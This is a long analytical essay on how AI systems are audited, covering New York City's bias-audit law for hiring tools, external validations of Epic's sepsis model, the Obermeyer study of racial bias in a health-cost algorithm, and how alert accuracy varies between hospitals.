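Davis and colleagues begin their review of AI audits with two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigators found that Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and that pilots had not been trained to deal with the resulting errors. Inspecting any one part might not have revealed the danger, because it came from how the software, the aircraft and the pilots worked together.

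Auditors in aviation had been checking such connections since the 1960s, so the crashes also show that a mature audit system can fail. AI auditors have barely started on the problem. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents to find the 58 they reviewed. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or described a method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

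They describe three places where an auditor might look for such failures, with examples from medicine. Patient records might become garbled on their way into a diagnostic model. Doctors might misuse or ignore the model's advice. Or a language model might write faulty summaries of patients' records, and a second model might then use those summaries to predict the patients' risk.

A good audit result for a model can be misleading about how well the model works in practice. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a hospital tool identifies 80% of patients who are about to deteriorate, but nurses, tired of false alarms, respond to only half of those warnings. The hospital then acts on the warnings for only 40% of these patients, and the audit misses this because it measured only the tool's detection rate.

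Of the 58 documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, 69% covered technical performance, but only 10.3% considered whether the connections between parts were compatible, and 6.9% considered who had authority to overrule the system or decide what to do about its faults. Fewer than 30% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, which companies often build into other products. Even in those audits, the model's supplier and the company using it rarely worked together. Since Davis and colleagues deliberately looked for audits that went beyond the model, AI audits in general probably neglect these questions even more. However, their searches ended in November 2024 and used academic databases, so they may have missed newer work and audits by companies or campaign groups.

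Health care accounted for 34.5% of the documents, hiring for 12.1%, and finance and transport for 5.2% each. Davis and colleagues suggest that health care leads because mistakes there are dangerous and tolerance for failure is low. These shares reflect how much attention researchers have paid to each sector rather than how reliable its audits are.

Some failures occur between organisations. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use records from one institution at another, such as a medical report or an educational certificate. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so each would have passed a separate audit even though the person couldn't get the service. Most of these cases did not involve AI, but the same thing could happen when a welfare office's software relies on a hospital's records. An aviation regulator can ground the whole aircraft,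 whereas in the Bangladeshi cases no institution was responsible for the connection between the two.

### Does the sector matter, or the auditor?

The five conditions may matter less than who the auditor is and whether anybody enforces the result. On this view, audits look stronger in some sectors mainly because those sectors have independent auditors and powerful regulators. If so, giving hiring or lending the same institutions would remove most of the difference.

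The Gujarat pollution experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, because new rules for auditors sharply reduced false reports within a single sector. The flattering results IBM got when it retested its own face recognition product also support it.

But Gujarat already met most of the five conditions, including a legal limit, repeatable readings and a regulator with real powers. The experiment shows how much independence can add in those circumstances, but not what it would achieve if nobody agreed on the limit or could measure the smoke.

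An independent auditor can also miss a problem that its criteria don't cover. NIST regularly tests face recognition products, but Raji and colleagues report that it did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. It had the software and the expertise, but equal accuracy was not yet one of its criteria. By contrast, they say the FDA has largely relied on companies' own tests of AI medical devices, which use limited data from past cases. Hospitals may be able to follow every patient, but that is of little use if the regulator doesn't ask them to.

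Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, take a position between the two explanations. After comparing nine American audit regimes in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance, they argue that an auditor has to suit the industry. Public bodies tend to be more involved when the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and the companies' claims are expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors.

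Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of these regimes worked well. They assumed, following earlier research on governance, that a good match makes an audit more effective. Their findings do complicate comparisons between sectors, however. If governments give the most dangerous industries the most independent auditors, aviation will differ from hiring in both danger and auditor independence, and either could explain why its audits are better.

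The sector limits what an audit can prove, because even a fully independent auditor can't know what the 800 refused applicants would have done. Independence affects whether the auditor reports what the evidence shows, and enforcement affects whether the company responds. Enforcement can sometimes also improve the evidence, as when a regulator makes a lender approve a random sample of the people it would have refused. A government could therefore pay to remove some of the sector's limits.

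An experiment could show how much each explanation contributes. Within a group of lenders and a group of hospitals, researchers could randomly select some organisations to choose their own auditor and give the rest an assigned auditor paid from a central fund. They would plant known faults in copies of the systems and count how many the auditors found and reported. If independence matters most, the assigned auditors should do about equally well in both sectors, and better than the auditors that organisations chose themselves. If the sector matters most, even the assigned auditors should miss many more faults at the lenders than at the hospitals. To test the effect of enforcement, researchers could compare audits of the same product in places with different penalties.

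A cheaper method would be to compare one auditor's work across many sectors. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) draws on audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, including health care, financial services, policing and education. If the same auditor could reach firm conclusions about hospital tools but not about lending models, its skill and methods would probably not explain the difference. Its contracts might still have differed, so researchers would need to know who paid for each audit and what access the auditor had.

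Judging what an audit shows also requires access to its report. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across the Global South in ten years, although hospitals, lenders and employers there face many of the same technical problems as those elsewhere. In Latin America, it identifies only one fully published audit of a deployed AI system by a contracted auditor, which examined Robot Laura, a system used with patients in Brazil. Auditors also completed work on a child welfare system and an employment system, but the results were never released.

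## What have mandatory bias audits of hiring tools shown?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it chose hiring software. Hiring looked promising because American employers already had a common measure of bias. But most employers that researchers checked had published no audit, and the audits that exist can rarely show whether a particular employer's tool treats people of different races or sexes alike.

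### What the law requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or might be promoted. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Software that transcribes interviews doesn't count, nor does a tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply, since those people aren't applicants yet.

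An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city has no list of approved auditors. The legal duty falls on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor and can't see how the tools work.

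The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, though it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

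The law sets no pass mark. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, though it would still have to obey the laws against discrimination, which a different city agency enforces. According to Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*, the idea was that applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer ones.

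### How the auditor calculates the ratio

If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, in this case the men, which gives 0.8.

The ratio of 0.8 is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, and it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced one fewer woman. The rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, uses it as a guide, but a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated.

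Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Seven racial and ethnic categories produce up to 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

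Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is enough. The auditor of such a tool counts the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Fixing the cutoff beforehand stops an auditor from picking a flattering one, but few employers advance half of their applicants. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

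### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant might. They had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on two job sites. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers couldn't show that any of the other employers had broken the law, although the result looks like widespread noncompliance. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a tool at all, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have emailed notices to applicants without posting them, posted the audit where nobody could find it, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues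 use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer has done anything wrong.

The uncertainty comes from the law's definition of a covered tool. If two employers use identical software but one gives slightly more weight to a recruiter's opinion, only the other will need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the software against the recruiter. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

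The students searched only a few months after enforcement began and looked at employers that tend to hire Cornell University graduates, so the share with audits may differ among other employers and may have risen since. The main problem, which a longer search would not have solved, is that nobody can calculate what share of employers using covered tools comply without knowing how many such employers there are.

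There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. The students found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Another employer removed its report, which had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have just stopped using the tool in New York.

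An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing audit results. A single violation that lasts all year would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would give plaintiffs useful evidence.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named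 it, one type of job.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from comparing men with women overall.

This result looks much worse than nine low ratios out of 386, partly because the two studies counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. If each ratio had a 2% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, an audit with 23 ratios would have a 37% chance of including at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

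Some of the groups are small enough for a low ratio to arise by chance, and the formula compares every group with whichever one did best, which lowers the ratios, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. Of the results that included a low ratio, 41% showed a non-white group selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. Employers have published so many low ratios that they are unlikely to be hiding every unfavourable result, though some may hide the worst.

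It is also hard to tell what the ratios describe, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers needn't be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose one employer's tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. Nine other employers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants, advance 40 men and 40 women apiece. The pooled rates are 400 out of 1,000 men and 380 out of 1,000 women, so the first employer can post a ratio of 0.95.

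Gerchick and colleagues usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. The airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's tools, conducted by DCI Consulting Group, that appeared to contain some of the same results. Pooling data from several employers could explain the overlap and would be legal, but someone applying to Pfizer learns little about the company from figures that may describe applicants to an airline.

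An employer without enough real data may use "test data" instead, and about 16% of the reports did so. The city set no requirements for test data so that better methods could develop. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which has no race or sex bias but provides no information about the tool. Another auditor's test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

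Real data can be unsuitable too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out that the law doesn't limit where the data come from or what period they cover. They suspect that the applicants in some audits weren't from New York, based on the demographic mix. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits. They want the law to require data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

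The audits also varied in how they calculated impact ratios. No ratio should exceed 1, because the formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits included one that did. In most of these, the auditor had combined results in a way that could mean groups were compared with one that wasn't the most selected. Two of the audited tools were meant to detect cheating, so being "selected" was bad for the applicant and a high ratio was unfavorable to the group.

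Companies still drew confident conclusions. One dashboard marked every result for a tool green based only on test data. BABL AI, whose staff devised the criterion audit, gave "pass" verdicts in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool on anything. Its clients may have dropped the tools that failed, which would have left them with no duty to publish those audits. Readers can't tell whether that happened or whether BABL AI never fails a tool.

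### When nobody knows the applicants' race or sex

Missing demographic data is probably the most serious weakness of these audits. Applicants often don't have to state their race or sex, and many don't. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor reports how many applicants have missing data and leaves them out of the calculation.

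Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

A group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. Dividing both rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

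In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. The first two rows of the table show the ends of the range.

| The 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women, all rejected | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90/150 = 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
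| 30 rejected women and 20 selected men | 40/130 = 0.31 | 70/120 = 0.58 | 0.53 |

The audit would report 0.8, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At 1.2, women would be the most selected group, and men would have a ratio of 0.83 under the law's definition. So the auditor can't be sure whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule, or even which sex it favours.

In the audits that reported how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, depending on which groups those applicants belonged to. This is close to a worst case, since they are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. That assumption may be too favorable to the tools, because people who expect discrimination could be more likely to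 withhold the information. The calculation shows that many of the audits couldn't have ruled out bias, not that the tools are biased.

They recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants as well. This would rule out some possibilities, but not always the worst one. The last row of the table assumes the auditor knows that the tool selected 20 of the 50. If those 20 were all men and the 30 it rejected were all women, the ratio would still be 0.53.

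The city doesn't let auditors fill in missing demographic data by guessing people's race or sex from other information, such as their names. The ban avoids one source of error, but it also means that an employer with little demographic data can use test data instead, which it may obtain however it likes as long as it explains how. Employers that ask applicants fewer questions can therefore end up with more freedom to choose the audit's data. A better rule would require employers to invite every applicant to state their race and sex, keep the answers where recruiters can't see them, and publish the range of possible values beside each ratio.

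### What the city missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

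Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and whose work Gerchick and colleagues criticised, but their summary is at least as critical of the city as DLA Piper's. None of the potential violations has been proved, and one company may account for several.

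The 32 companies were also unusually cooperative. The city took their names from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The review found problems among companies that had at least tried to comply, and it did not measure how many others had ignored the law.

The city mostly waited for complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

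The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of the audits. But it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Both refusals are hard to defend. Investigating the potential violations would have meant checking at most 17 problems that another agency had already found.

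The department has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to companies, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether this extends to enforcing Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, announces no fines, though the department might not post them there.

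New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used for employment decisions, affect employees.

### What a perfect audit would still leave out

Even with complete data, a rigorous auditor and a regulator that checked the work, a bias audit wouldn't show whether a hiring tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that equal ratios don't show that a tool judges qualifications accurately. A low ratio also doesn't show that the tool judges them badly.

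To test that, an auditor would have to compare the tool's scores with how well people later performed at work, which the employer knows only for the people it hired.

The required ratios also leave out age and disability. Gerchick and colleagues report that nearly every audit covered only the categories the law required, and cite earlier research that attributes the law's narrow scope partly to industry lobbying. Yet the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023, concerned age discrimination. Wright and colleagues describe a system that automatically screened out all older applicants. An employer could use such a tool and still publish a Local Law 144 audit with excellent ratios for race and sex.

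Age would be fairly easy to add, since an auditor could compare applicants over and under 40 in the same way. Disability would be much harder. A video interview tool might mark down people with a speech impairment but not affect wheelchair users, so a single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide the problem. If the auditor counted each disability separately, many of the groups would fall under the 2% limit, and many people wouldn't disclose a disability to an employer. An auditor would learn more by asking people with different disabilities to try the tool.

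The ratios also don't show who gets the job, because they usually describe only one step in a process that may include other software, several interviews and a manager's opinion. An auditor could count offers as well as scores, but the law doesn't require it.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also warn that auditors depend on data the company supplies. They suggest that regulators randomly pick a small share of audited systems and examine them fully, running each tool to check that the data came from it. This resembles the repeat measurements that helped expose false pollution reports in Gujarat, and it should work reasonably well here because the law already defines the calculation. It would catch invented or selectively reported data, but not bias against a group that the calculation leaves out.

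### Other rules and lawsuits

Some other states have regulated the use of hiring tools more directly. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to a Washington Legal Foundation briefing (2026). New York's audit law has no such prohibition, although someone still has to detect the discrimination for the Illinois ban to be enforced. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing pressure on employers in California.

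Two lawsuits could change who is responsible for bias in hiring tools. One of them, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether a tool's vendor can itself face discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). If it can, vendors will have a much stronger reason to look for bias than they have under Local Law 144, which puts the duty to audit on their customers.

The other case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether a company that scores applicants is producing consumer reports about them, as a credit agency does, and therefore owes them certain disclosures. Auditors had examined Eightfold's matching tool under the New York law in 2023 and 2024, but an impact ratio has no bearing on whether applicants had a right to know about their scores.

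Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. Mills also reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Wright and colleagues had listed the risk of federal enforcement as one of the pressures meant to make New York's audits effective. If that risk fades, employers may be more willing to publish a ratio below 0.8, but they will have less reason to replace the tool that produced it.

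## What can an audit establish about a clinical tool?

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so an auditor can often check whether a clinical tool's predictions came true. Medicine also has a long tradition of randomised trials, which can show whether a tool's warnings help patients. A product regulator, the FDA in the United States, can keep an unsafe device off the market, and hiring has no close equivalent to such a regulator.

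The records have gaps, though, because they mostly contain the illnesses that staff noticed and treated. A harder problem is that a tool that works on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis so staff can respond to high scores. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but kept its workings private.

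In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on data from a place or period that the developer hadn't used to build it. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Of the roughly 6,900 patients with alerts, 843 had sepsis, so about one alert in eight was correct.

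The model's AUROC was 0.63, which means it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors, notes that the model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of the patients who had it, counting a case as missed if the patient did not get antibiotics promptly.

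In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. The Michigan team used criteria from American public health and insurance agencies. The definition matters a great deal because the first model treated antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, and a model that then raises its score will look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

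The researchers were independent of Epic but worked for the university whose hospital used the tool, so this was not strictly a third-party audit. It was closer to a customer checking a supplier. This is common in health care because the people with access to patients' records usually work where the patients are treated.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It can be trained further on each hospital's past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that it was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis. The changes addressed the main criticisms, though this doesn't prove that the Michigan study prompted them. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

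In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at all four. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the vendor's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Even so, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

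The study has two weaknesses that would affect almost any audit of a tool already in use. It counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so it left out untreated patients. Doctors could also see the alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to place those orders, the patient was more likely to be counted as a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

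The study also did not measure whether the model saved lives. A trial could measure that by showing the alerts for some randomly chosen patients and hiding them for others. Yasir Tarabichi, who co-wrote the study, had earlier run a randomised test of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department and found that patients got antibiotics sooner.

### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

The sepsis model was at least designed to predict the illness that doctors cared about, whereas the software mentioned earlier, which picked patients for extra care, predicted their medical costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined how one health system used this software. It automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra-care programme, and prompted doctors to consider anyone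 above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, as well as the patients' medical records. An auditor who tested only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. At a given level of health, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, probably because they faced more obstacles to getting care and had less trust in doctors, among other reasons. The software did not use race as an input, but it predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally sick white patients and therefore ranked them as less needy.

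If the scores had been adjusted so that Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy, the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. To test what caused the gap, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each model predicted.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs that fell on the top 3% |
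|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, at the price of a somewhat worse forecast of spending.

The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer, Optum, until they finished. When they shared the results, Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then had the software predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They measured this reduction on existing data, and at the time of publication they still hoped to put a better version into use.

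Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because doctors also helped decide who got extra care, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The researchers had checked this and found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. The programme's actual members were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

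An outside auditor with the wrong criterion could easily have approved the software. The Society of Actuaries had compared it with nine other widely used algorithms of the same kind, judging them by how well they predicted costs. The audit by Obermeyer and colleagues succeeded because they had medical records, which let them test the software against a criterion other than cost. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that follow-up work had found many other health systems using the software in much the same way, and that its maker estimated it screened 70 million people a year.

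### Why results differ between hospitals

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it gives a negative result for 90% of those who are not. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients. 20% of the patients are ill at the first hospital and 2% at the second.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 200 | 20 |
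| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 160/240 = 67% | 16/114 = 14% |

The test is equally good at both hospitals, but a nurse at the second will find that six alerts out of seven are wrong. With p as the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, the share of alerts that are right (the positive predictive value, or PPV) is:

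PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The sepsis study shows that sensitivity and specificity also change between hospitals, so a central laboratory can't measure them once and have each hospital put its own prevalence into the formula. Wong and colleagues chose an alert threshold for each health system so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases there.

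| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan had the least reliable alerts because the model raised far more false alarms there. Based on prevalence alone, MetroHealth's alerts would have been the least reliable. At a hospital with Michigan's specificity and MetroHealth's prevalence, only about 6% of alerts would have been correct.

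The model probably does better with patients who arrive with sepsis than with those who develop it in hospital, whose illnesses tend to be more complicated. Emory and MetroHealth had more patients who arrived with sepsis, while Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with sicker patients who stay longer. Each system had also trained the model on its own patients, so the four models were not identical. If a laboratory had recommended Emory's threshold of 37 to everyone, Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases.

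A hospital's testing routine also affects how many cases a model can catch. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before having that test. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining cases, so at Michigan the model would have given useful warning in about 42% of all cases. A hospital might improve that figure more by speeding up its blood tests than by buying a better model.

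A central audit can still show that a tool predicts the wrong outcome, that it fails badly at every site tested, or that the vendor's definition of success isn't one a doctor would accept. Tests at several sites can also show how widely the results vary. Outside tests of the first sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). These results would give a hospital reason to be careful, but they wouldn't show how well the model would work there. A central audit also can't show which threshold the hospital should use or whether its nurses have time for the alerts.

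Local tests are imprecise at small hospitals because they see few cases. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a hospital needs 1,000 patients to see 20 cases. If the tool catches 12 of them, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%, so the tool could be poor or quite good. With 200 cases and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%, but the hospital would need 10,000 patients. Small hospitals would therefore do better to combine a local check with results from similar hospitals than to rely on either alone.

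### The medical algorithmic audit

A hospital also can't learn from an accuracy figure which mistakes a tool makes. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), by Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues, adapts SMACTR, the procedure for auditing a product before launch, to find these mistakes in clinical tools.

The auditor starts with the clinical task and works out how the tool could fail, which part of the system could cause each failure, and what would happen to the patient. With a sepsis model, for instance, a late laboratory result might lower a patient's score. A missed case could end in death, while a false alarm might take a few minutes of a nurse's time or lead to unnecessary antibiotics. An auditor who knows this can weight the two errors differently.

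Liu, Glocker and colleagues then suggest several ways to test for errors. In exploratory error analysis, the auditor looks for patterns in the tool's individual mistakes. In subgroup testing, the auditor measures performance separately for groups of patients, which can be defined by disease or scanner as well as by age or race. As in SMACTR, the auditor also tries inputs that are likely to make the tool fail.

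Testing the model by care setting could have added to the 2026 sepsis study. Wong and colleagues broke down the results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from each group's sepsis rate. But they did not test the model separately in the emergency department, on the wards and in intensive care, although they suspected that the setting mattered.

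The procedure makes the developer and the people who use the tool jointly responsible for auditing. This is sensible, since a hospital sees the failures and the developer can fix them, but it leaves less of a role for a third party. The procedure also depends on the data available. *Machine Learning for Health* (2021) points out that auditors often lack basic details, such as which device produced an image, and so can't check whether a tool fails on certain devices. Like SMACTR, the procedure has no pass mark.

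### The dispute over assurance laboratories

Few hospitals have the staff to do all this for every tool they buy. At the end of 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to do some of this work. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes the laboratories as independent and certified. They would test a tool before hospitals bought it, so that hundreds of hospitals wouldn't each have to repeat the work. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 laboratories across the country, located to reflect its different populations.

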